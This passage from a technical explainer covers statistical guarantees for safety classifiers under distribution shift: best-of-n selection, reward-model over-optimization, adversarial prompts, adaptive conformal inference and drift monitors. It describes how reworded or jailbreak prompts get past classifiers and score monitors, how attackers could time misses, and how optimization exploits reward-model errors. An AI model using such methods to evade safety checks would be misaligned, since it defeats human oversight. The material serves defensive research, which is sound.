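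In general, this calculation requires the full joint density and a sum over every ordering. In repeated design, the unknown distribution of labels given inputs cancels, leaving only the probabilities with which the program chose each input. The number of terms still grows quickly, and with 32 initial examples, the fifth design step has 37! ≈ 10^43 orderings. But because the initial examples are independent draws from one distribution, the exact weights need only about 52 million terms. Prinster and colleagues approximate these weights by using only the most recent steps, which takes about 1,300 terms for two steps.

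The approximation has no exact guarantee, but in tests with a linear model it kept coverage at or above the target over five design steps. Methods that ignored the feedback or allowed for only one step of it fell short. With a neural network, using the last three or four steps was enough to maintain coverage for ten rounds, although some intervals were infinite. Limiting how strongly the program could favor particular inputs made the intervals finite without losing coverage.

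Off-policy prediction, which uses data collected under an old decision rule to predict what would happen under a new one, also relies on known probabilities. Suppose a platform has been warning a random 10% of senders and plans to warn 40%, and its operator wants to predict whether a sender will post another harmful message within a week. If the operator treats the warning as part of the input, the density ratios are the same as in the screening example, 4 for warned senders and 0.667 for the others. The platform recorded the warning probabilities, so the operator doesn't need to estimate these ratios.

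To predict an outcome before deciding whether to warn, the operator can keep every warned sender and a random one in six of the others (rejection sampling), then calibrate on those records without using the warning as an input. This works only if the old rule sometimes took each action the new rule can take, and if each sender responds to a warning the same way when warnings become more common.

### Choosing the safest-looking of n outputs

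Best-of-n sampling applies the same kind of optimization to the outputs of a generator, such as a language model. The generator produces n independent outputs for a prompt, a classifier scores each one for safety, and the operator uses the highest-scoring one. P is now the population of single outputs, and Q is the population of selected ones.

Let F(s) be the fraction of single outputs that score at or below s, and assume for now that scores have no ties. An output with score s wins if the other n−1 all score lower, which has probability F(s)^(n−1), and any of the n outputs could be the winner. The density ratio is therefore

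w = n · F(s)^(n−1).

The ratio is close to 0 for low scores and reaches its maximum, n, at the highest score. The ratio bound B is therefore n for any classifier and generator.

The divergences follow from replacing each score with u = F(s), which is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under P and has density n·u^(n−1) under Q:

- **KL divergence** is the average of ln n + (n−1) ln u under Q. The average of ln u under Q is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n−1)/n.
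- **Chi-squared divergence** is the integral of n²·u^(2n−2) from 0 to 1, minus 1, which is n²/(2n−1) − 1.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the KL formula, which researchers have often treated as exact, is only an upper bound when the same output can occur more than once. With two equally likely outputs, for example, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69, however large n is. The formula is accurate when every output is very improbable, as with long texts. The ratio bound of n holds in either case.

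Suppose 0.1% of single outputs are unsafe and n = 100. The selected output can be unsafe only if at least one of the 100 is, which has probability 1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%. This worst case occurs if the classifier scores every unsafe output above every safe one. The table compares this exact worst-case probability with the limits from the general bounds. The figures are new calculations from the formulas above, not published results.

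| What the operator uses | Value at n = 100 | Limit on unsafe selected outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The selection rule itself | n = 100 | 9.5% |
| Ratio bound, B · P(error) | 100 | 10% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 49.3 | 22% |
| KL divergence | 3.62 nats | 62% |
| Total variation | 0.945 | 95% |

The divergence limits are loose because each ball contains distributions that best-of-100 cannot produce. The worst distribution in the KL ball makes unsafe outputs about 620 times as common, while best-of-100 can make any output at most 100 times as common.

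The 9.5% limit applies to any rule for picking one of the 100 outputs, including a rule that uses a different classifier. It also holds if the rate of unsafe outputs varies between prompts, as long as the average is 0.1%. If all the unsafe outputs came from 1% of prompts, and 10% of the outputs for each of those prompts were unsafe, selection could make nearly every answer to those prompts unsafe, but the overall rate could not exceed 1%.

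This generality requires many labels. To show this way, with 95% confidence, that best-of-100 gives an unsafe output at most 1% of the time, the operator must show that at most 0.01% of single outputs are unsafe, which takes about 30,000 labeled outputs with none unsafe. If the operator instead runs best-of-100 and labels only the selected outputs, 299 labels with none unsafe are enough, though this requires generating 29,900 outputs. This second result covers only the generator, classifier, prompts and n that the operator tested.

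### Why errors at the top of the score range matter most

The actual unsafe rate depends on where in the score range the classifier makes its mistakes. With n = 100, 63% of selected outputs come from the top 1% of scores, and 9.5% from the top 0.1%. Mistakes on low-scoring outputs hardly matter, because those outputs are almost never selected.

Suppose again that 0.1% of single outputs are unsafe, and that the classifier scores 90% of these below every safe output and the other 10% above every safe output. It then ranks a random unsafe output below a random safe one 90% of the time.

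| n | Unsafe rate after selection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% |
| 2 | 0.02% |
| 10 | 0.10% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |

Choosing the higher-scoring of two outputs removes almost all the unsafe outputs that the classifier recognizes. Increasing n further mainly makes it more likely that the candidates include an unsafe output that the classifier overrates. At n = 100, the selected output is ten times as likely to be unsafe as a single output generated without selection.

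Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) analyze this pattern for reward models, which score how good an output is, in *Whether or Where?* They plot the average true quality of outputs at each score rank. If quality never falls as the rank rises, increasing n never lowers the average quality of the selected output. If quality rises and then falls near the top, the average quality of the selected output does the same as n grows. They show that errors confined to the top fraction δ of scores can change this average by at most 1 − (1−δ)^n times the range of possible quality. Errors in the top 0.01% therefore have almost no effect at n = 10, and testing at one value of n cannot rule out a decline at larger values.

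The effect of increasing n also depends on how the classifier's errors are distributed. Suppose the score equals the true quality plus independent noise, and true quality is bounded. With normally distributed noise, a larger n always helps. With heavy-tailed noise, where extreme errors are more common, very high scores eventually carry no information about quality, so selection becomes no better than choosing at random. It can be worse than random if the noise isn't independent and is largest for the worst outputs.

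### Limiting the KL divergence during training

Operators also train generators to produce outputs with high scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a reward model that learned from people's choices between pairs of outputs. Training usually maximizes

(average score) − β · KL(Q‖P),

where P is now the generator before training and Q the generator after it. The best possible solution multiplies the probability of each output by exp(score/β) and rescales, just as the protein designer's rule does with λ = 1/β.

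The penalty discourages large changes on average, but it does not cap the density ratio. A generator could raise its rate of unsafe outputs from 0.1% to 30% without changing anything else about its outputs. Each unsafe output would then be 300 times as likely, yet the KL divergence would be only 1.5 nats, less than half that of best-of-100. An operator who knows only the divergence would have to keep it below 0.34 nats to guarantee an unsafe rate of at most 9.5%, and even best-of-3 has a divergence of 0.43 nats.

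The divergence also depends on the scores and on how training went, so β alone does not determine it. The operator can estimate the divergence after training from the probabilities that the original and trained models assign to generated texts. These probabilities also give each output's density ratio, so the operator can reject outputs whose ratio exceeds a limit B and generate new ones. The density ratio for the accepted outputs is then at most B divided by the fraction accepted. With B = 100 and 80% accepted for every prompt, it is at most 125, which limits the unsafe rate to 12.5%.

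### Measured over-optimization of reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of how far optimization can go before it does harm. Human labels are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, and trained smaller proxy models on its choices. They then optimized outputs against the proxies and measured the gold score. It rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the average gold score relative to the starting generator:

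- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy model and have to be fitted to data in each case. The first formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the starting level at twice that value, where the KL divergence is four times what it was at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

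Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. In these experiments, adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, although this may depend on the training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that learn directly from preferences without a separate reward model.

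Later work examines how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model true quality as normally distributed with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the fraction of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term limits what any shift of size K can achieve. The second applies because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the model assumes that they reveal nothing about any others. Once K is well above ln(pM), further optimization brings little benefit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

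They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 outputs per prompt. As M grew from 600 to 300,000, the best achievable gold score rose roughly in line with √(ln M), which increases by only 40% over that range. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted about equally well. The results may differ for human preferences because a model supplied the gold scores.

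Over-optimization does not always occur. Gui and colleagues used a public dataset from 2024 to examine 13 reward models on five tasks, with up to 32 outputs per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, the outputs with the top eighth of scores were worse than average, and all six were on the same programming task. With one model, Eurus-RM-7B, correctness peaked at n = 2 and fell 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With three others, best-of-32 was 8 to 17 points worse than a single output. On a separate set of mathematics problems, none of the four reward models tested showed a clear decline up to n = 256 when given both the question and the answer.

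Researchers have tried several ways to prevent the decline. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites evidence that combining several reward models reduces the problem without eliminating it, and proposes selecting outputs more pessimistically. Soft selection picks randomly among the candidates but favors high scores, so one overrated output is less likely to be chosen. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of models that control robots, soft selection improved some outcomes, but no single setting was best for every measure and type of error. Gui and colleagues instead capped n wherever labeled data showed a decline. On the six problem combinations, the cap raised correctness by 9.2 points over best-of-32, about as much as soft selection did.

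### When the score changes its meaning

Best-of-n exploits errors that the classifier already makes. It changes how often each score occurs, but not the mixture of outputs at a given score. If 0.2% of single outputs with a certain score are unsafe, then 0.2% of selected outputs with that score are unsafe too. An operator who has measured the unsafe rate at every score can therefore calculate the unsafe rate of selected outputs for any n. The exact solution to the KL-penalized problem also leaves the mixture at each score unchanged, because its density ratio for a given prompt depends only on the score.

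Actual training may not produce that solution, because it changes the generator's parameters, which can make some high-scoring outputs much more common than others with the same score. Suppose the classifier gives only two scores. Before training, 10% of outputs score high, and 0.2% of those are unsafe, compared with 1% of the low-scoring ones. After training, 90% score high. If the unsafe rate at each score stayed the same, the overall rate would be 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.28%. But if training also shifted the generator toward a style that makes unsafe outputs score high, the unsafe rate among high-scoring outputs might rise to 5%, and the overall rate would be 4.6%.

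Weights based only on the score cannot correct for this change, just as they cannot when senders switch to new euphemisms. Weights based on the full text could, but if the new style was extremely rare before training, the old labeled outputs probably contain no examples of it.

The experiments of Gao and colleagues do not separate these two effects, because they compare average proxy and gold scores instead of the quality of outputs with the same score. An operator can separate them by labeling some of the trained generator's outputs. Among 300 high-scoring outputs, about one at most would be unsafe if the unsafe rate were 0.2%, and about 15 if it were 5%. If the operator then applies best-of-n to the trained generator, the worst-case limit must be calculated from the generator's unsafe rate after training. If that rate is 4.6%, up to 99% of the outputs selected by best-of-100 could be unsafe.

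## Safety classifiers facing adversarial prompts

Operators often screen prompts to a language model with a safety classifier, and some users reword a harmful request until it gets past the classifier. With best-of-n sampling, operators know the selection rule, so they can bound the increase in the rate of unsafe outputs at a factor of n, but no such rule describes how users write prompts.

### When the target population depends on the errors

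Suppose that a fraction θ of target prompts come from attackers, who send only prompts that the classifier gets wrong, and the rest come from P. Let e be the error rate under P. In the simplest case, attackers pick at random among the misclassified source prompts. The density ratio is then 1 − θ + θ/e for misclassified prompts and 1 − θ for all others, and the target error rate is

(1 − θ)e + θ.

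With e = 1% and θ = 5%, the largest ratio is 5.95 and the target error is 5.95%. If the developers reduce the source error to 0.1%, the largest ratio rises to about 51 and the target error falls only to 5.1%. A better classifier's mistakes may be harder to find, but its error rate on P does not measure that difficulty.

Each text keeps its correct label, so this is a pure covariate shift, and weighted methods would apply if the operator knew the ratio. But the ratio depends on which prompts the classifier gets wrong, and weights fitted to last month's traffic correct only for last month's attacks. If attackers switch to a different kind of prompt, the target population can change by θ in total variation, and coverage can fall by the same amount. That is only 5 percentage points here, but if attackers send nearly all the harmful prompts, the false-negative rate could rise to almost 100%.

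A patient attacker needs to find only one small region where the classifier fails. After 10,000 validation prompts without a mistake, the test set bound still allows an error rate of 0.03%, and attackers who find the prompts that the classifier gets wrong can succeed every time. If their region is as rare as the one-in-a-million region described earlier, 99% of validation sets this size will contain no prompts from it, and clipping its density ratio at 10 would add a bias almost equal to the attackers' share of the traffic. If the region has no source mass, the two-worlds argument applies, and unlabeled prompts provide no information about the classifier's errors there.

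Adversarial prompts can raise a classifier's error rate even when they were not written to attack that classifier. WildGuardMix is a public collection of ordinary prompts and adversarial rewrites, which express harmful requests in less obvious ways. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on the ordinary prompts to sort prompts into one safe class and 13 risk classes. Its accuracy was 78.5% on 8,584 ordinary prompts and 59.1% on 6,404 rewrites, so the error rate nearly doubled. In some of these errors, the classifier mistook one kind of risk for another and would still have flagged the prompt. But the rewrites were written before the classifier was trained, and attackers who could test prompts against it might raise the error rate further.

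### False alarms on legitimate email

Attackers have less influence over false positives. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, calibrate an email filter on legitimate emails alone. For a new email with suspicion score s, they compute

p = (1 + number of calibration emails that score at least s) / (n + 1),

and the filter acts if p is at most α. By the usual ranking argument, it acts on at most a fraction α of legitimate emails, provided that these come from the same population as the calibration emails. Attackers who reword phishing emails do not change that population, so the guarantee survives. However, it does not limit how many phishing emails get through.

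Bista and colleagues tested conformal calibration with 2,000 calibration emails and α = 1%. With scores from Claude Sonnet 4, an older language model, a threshold chosen on validation data wrongly flagged 4.0% of legitimate emails. Conformal calibration reduced this to 0.8%, but the share of unwanted emails caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. The model used only 11 distinct scores, which left few thresholds to choose from. With GPT-4o, which used 10, the conformal threshold caught only 56.4% of unwanted emails.

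Control of the false-positive rate weakened when the legitimate emails came from a different source than those used for calibration. A BERT model calibrated on emails from the company Enron wrongly flagged 2.1% of legitimate emails in another collection, SpamAssassin. GPT-4o, calibrated on SpamAssassin and tested on Enron, wrongly flagged 1.7%. Claude wrongly flagged less than 1% whichever of the two collections it was calibrated on.

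Bista and colleagues give the familiar bound on the error rate under shift, which is α plus the total variation distance between the two populations of legitimate emails. That distance is probably large, since a simple text classifier identified the source of an email with 97.7% accuracy. The bound would also hold using the distance between the two populations' score distributions, but estimating that distance requires emails from the new source that someone has confirmed are legitimate.

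### Adjusting the threshold after every mistake

An operator who learns the true label after each prediction can do without any assumption about how the data change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, run conformal prediction at a level α_t that changes after every example:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if the prediction set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 10% and γ = 0.005, the value in their experiments, each miss lowers α_t by 0.45 percentage points, which makes later sets larger. Each success raises it by 0.05 points, so nine successes cancel one miss. The long-run guarantee follows in three steps:

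1. If α_t falls below 0, the next set contains every label and cannot miss, so α_t rises. If α_t exceeds 1, the next set is empty and must miss, so α_t falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
2. Adding up the updates over T examples gives α_{T+1} − α_1 = γ(Tα − number of misses).
3. Step 1 limits the left side, so the fraction of misses differs from α by at most (max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ) / (Tγ).

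With a starting value of α_1 = 10%, this limit is 18 percentage points after 1,000 examples and 1.8 points after 10,000. The proof makes no assumption about where the examples come from, so the guarantee holds even against an attacker who sees every prediction set and reacts to it.

But a guarantee on the long-run average miss rate does not bound the probability of an error on the next prompt. An operator could meet the guarantee by returning every label nine times out of ten and no label the tenth time. An attacker can also influence when the misses occur. Starting from α_t = 10%, the sets can miss 23 times in a row before they have to include every label. 200 easy prompts that the sets cover would first raise α_t to 20%, which allows 45 misses in a row. If 5% of prompts are harmful, the sets could miss every one of them indefinitely while the overall miss rate stayed at 10%.

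Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of stock prices. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, coverage with a fixed level fell during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, coverage averaged over 500 trading days at a time differed from 90% by no more than chance would explain.

Later versions are designed to adapt better. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) also bounds coverage over shorter periods, if the scores vary smoothly enough. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) revises past prediction errors so that the prediction sets adjust sooner, but it still guarantees coverage only over the long run. All these methods need the true outcome after each prediction. For stock prices it is known the next day, but for a screening system someone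 has to review the prompt.

### Buying labels by declining to predict

If people reviewed every prompt, the classifier would be unnecessary. In the setting that Skalse and colleagues study, the system either acts on a prediction set or sends the prompt to a reviewer, who supplies the label. Nobody ever checks the sets that the system acts on. Their method, online conformal prediction with queries (OCPQ), works as follows:

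1. The operator lists K thresholds between 0 and 1. A threshold m includes every label whose probability is within m of the highest one, so m = 0 normally gives a single label and m = 1 gives all of them.
2. The system sends each prompt to a reviewer with probability ε.
3. When a label arrives, the system calculates what every threshold would have earned. The reward is 1 − m(1 − β) if the set contains the label and 0 if it does not. The operator chooses β, and a higher value puts more emphasis on coverage.
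4. The system adds 1 − (1 − reward)/ε to each threshold's running total. After a prompt that it did not send to a reviewer, it adds 1 to every total.
5. To make a prediction, the system picks a threshold at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially with the totals.

On average, step 4 adds ε − (1 − reward) + (1 − ε), which equals the reward. The totals are therefore unbiased estimates of the reward each threshold would have earned, even though the system receives few labels.

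For a stream of T prompts and a query rate of T^(−1/3), the expected coverage is at least

β − (2√(ln K) + 1) / T^(1/3),

counting every query as a miss. To see why, note that m = 1 always covers the true label and earns β each time, so the best fixed threshold earns at least βT in total. A result from online learning shows that the method's expected total falls short of the best fixed threshold's by at most (2√(ln K) + 1) · T^(2/3). No prompt earns more than 1, so the number of covered prompts is at least the total reward. Dividing by T gives the bound.

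The bound is loose for short streams. With the 6,404 WildGuardMix rewrites and 32 thresholds, it subtracts 25 percentage points from β, so β = 75% guarantees only about 50% coverage. Reducing the subtracted term to 5 points would take about 840,000 prompts, with reviewers labeling about 8,900 of them. Measured coverage was much higher than the bound. At β = 75%, it was 77.6% with 8 thresholds and 72.1% with 64. Using 64 thresholds instead of 8 reduced the average set from 5.75 labels to 2.99.

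Skalse and colleagues also compared OCPQ with adaptive conformal inference, which they calibrated on 2,141 ordinary prompts. The adaptive method used every label, while OCPQ used about 5%, or roughly 350 labels for the rewrites. At similar coverage, the adaptive method gave modestly smaller prediction sets.

OCPQ's guarantee also assumes a weaker attacker, one who fixes the whole stream of prompts in advance, perhaps with full knowledge of the classifier and the method. It does not cover an attacker who rewords a prompt after seeing it blocked. Adaptive conformal inference covers that case but requires a label for every prompt.

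### Testing whether the error rate has risen

An operator with some labels from live traffic can also leave the threshold alone and test whether the error rate has risen. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) describes a test that raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on the deployed error rate exceeds an upper bound on the source error rate plus a tolerance. The tolerance lets the operator ignore harmless shifts. The lower bound holds at all sample sizes at once, so the operator can check it after every label. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, even if the population keeps drifting within the tolerance.

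One way to construct such a test is to bet against the claim that the error rate is acceptable. The operator starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each new label at odds that would give no expected profit if the claim were true. If the claim is true, the probability that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1/20, by Ville's inequality. The further the true error rate is above the acceptable one, the faster the money grows.

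In the text-screening example, the upper bound on the source error was 1.18%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the test measures evidence that the deployment error exceeds 2.18%. If the error rises to 2.5%, even the best bets need about 13,000 labels on average to reach 20 units. If it rises to 20.3%, they need about 15. When reviewers label a random 1% of messages, collecting those labels takes about 1.3 million messages in the first case and 1,500 in the second.

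These delays assume that the test begins when the shift does. If the operator has already collected 10,000 labels with an error rate of 1% and the rate jumps to 20.3%, the running average takes about 650 more labels to exceed 2.18%. Starting a new test at every label avoids this delay, but false alarms will eventually occur, the first after at least 1/δ labels on average. With δ = 1/10,000, the test would detect the jump after about 35 labels.

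Podkopaev and Ramdas tested their method on altered images of handwritten digits. Moving the digit within the image was the only alteration that consistently caused a harmful rise in errors, although it looks the least serious to a person. A second test used photographs with three levels of added fog, and only the heaviest fog consistently reduced coverage by more than the tolerance.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a betting test that uses a verifier's scores for each step of a model's output instead of labels. The bets depend on how likely those scores are for successful and unsuccessful outputs. The operator must estimate these probabilities from calibration data, which weakens the guarantee. Attacks that change the scores would make these estimates outdated.

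### Alarms that use no labels

Monitors often track a classifier's inputs or scores because labels are slow to obtain. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) distinguishes these from what the operator needs to know, which is whether the classifier's verdicts are correct under the operator's own policy.

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a score monitor on four classifiers and five kinds of shift, including paraphrases, mixed languages and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards). Each of the 800 runs streamed 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The monitor compared the classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with those from the start of the stream. It raised an alarm when the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions exceeded a limit calibrated on harmless streams.

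The monitor eventually raised an alarm in every run. In 86.8% of runs, it raised the alarm after the shift and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. With windows of 100 scores, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. Average delays ranged from 24 to 94 prompts across combinations of classifier and shift. The monitor raised a false alarm on between 2.0% and 9.5% of harmless streams, depending on the classifier.

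These results do not show that the monitor detects a rise in errors. Most of the shifted prompts were harmful, so a classifier that flagged all of them correctly would also have set off the alarm. When Leong used 22 prompts altered to get past one of the classifiers, that classifier's monitor missed the shift in 38 of 40 runs. An altered prompt gets past a classifier by receiving a score typical of harmless prompts, so these attacks may barely change the score distribution.

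Attacks can also be too rare for a monitor to detect. In a simulation, the monitor detected the change 80% of the time only when at least 20% of prompts were shifted. A detector that accumulates small deviations caught a shift in 4% of prompts after about 930 prompts, but two tests of its false-alarm rate on varied harmless traffic gave contradictory results. The original monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on such traffic, and recalibrating it on the same kind of traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

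After an alarm, Leong recalibrated the prediction sets with estimated density ratios. This had little effect for three of the four classifiers. The model that estimated the ratios separated source and target prompts perfectly, so every calibration prompt received the minimum weight. The effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which would normally suggest a mild shift.

Reducing the classifiers' internal representations to 32 dimensions before estimating the ratios raised coverage on jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, against a target of 90%. No theorem guarantees this improvement, because the calibration prompts were all harmless and the shifted prompts were all labeled harmful.

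### What restores a guarantee, and what it costs

An operator can use strategic conformal prediction after specifying which changes attackers can make. The method produces larger prediction sets and does not protect against other changes. For images, the operator might specify small differences in pixel values, but text has no equally natural measure of a small change.

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) therefore specify a region of the classifier's internal representations by drawing boxes around those of 10,000 known harmful prompts. The classifier's last step is a weighted sum of the coordinates, followed by a function that never decreases as the sum increases. The lowest score in a box therefore comes from setting each coordinate to whichever end of its range gives the lower sum. If that score is above the flagging threshold, the classifier flags every prompt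 whose representation falls in the box.

For all three toxicity classifiers tested, every arrangement of boxes contained a point that the classifier would let through. Such a point may not correspond to any real text, so it does not prove that an attack exists. Even a successful certificate would have covered a limited share of harmful prompts. For the largest classifier, a single box around 9,900 harmful prompts contained only 23% of the harmful prompts held back for testing.

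A cap on the density ratio gives a simpler bound. If attackers could only choose among n prompts drawn from P, the cap would be n, as in best-of-n sampling. A limit on attempts could justify that cap, but not if attackers write their own prompts, share attempts between accounts or practice on a copy of the classifier. The bound also requires many labeled prompts. With a cap of 100, guaranteeing a target error of at most 5% requires a source error of at most 0.05%, and verifying that takes about 6,000 labeled prompts classified without a mistake.

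Labeling a random sample of live traffic can bound the rate of missed harmful prompts without assumptions about the attacks, provided that attackers cannot predict which prompts reviewers will check. The sample must include prompts that the classifier passed. If reviewers check 3,000 prompts and find no missed harmful ones, then missed harmful prompts were at most 0.1% of traffic in that period, with 95% confidence. If 1% of traffic is harmful, the classifier could still have missed a tenth of the harmful prompts. At that rate of harmful traffic, showing that it missed at most 1% of them would take about 30,000 labeled prompts with no misses by the classifier.

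Reviewers can check prompts with uncertain scores more often and weight each label by the inverse of the prompt's selection probability. But the classifier may confidently score a successful attack as safe, so reviewers must also check some prompts with confidently safe scores.

The resulting bound covers only the period of the sample, and attackers may find a new weakness the next day. If they do, the harm done before an alarm depends on the labeling rate. In the screening example, if the error rate jumps to 20.3% and reviewers label 1% of messages, the classifier makes about 300 errors before the betting test detects the change. Labeling 2% of messages would halve that number.
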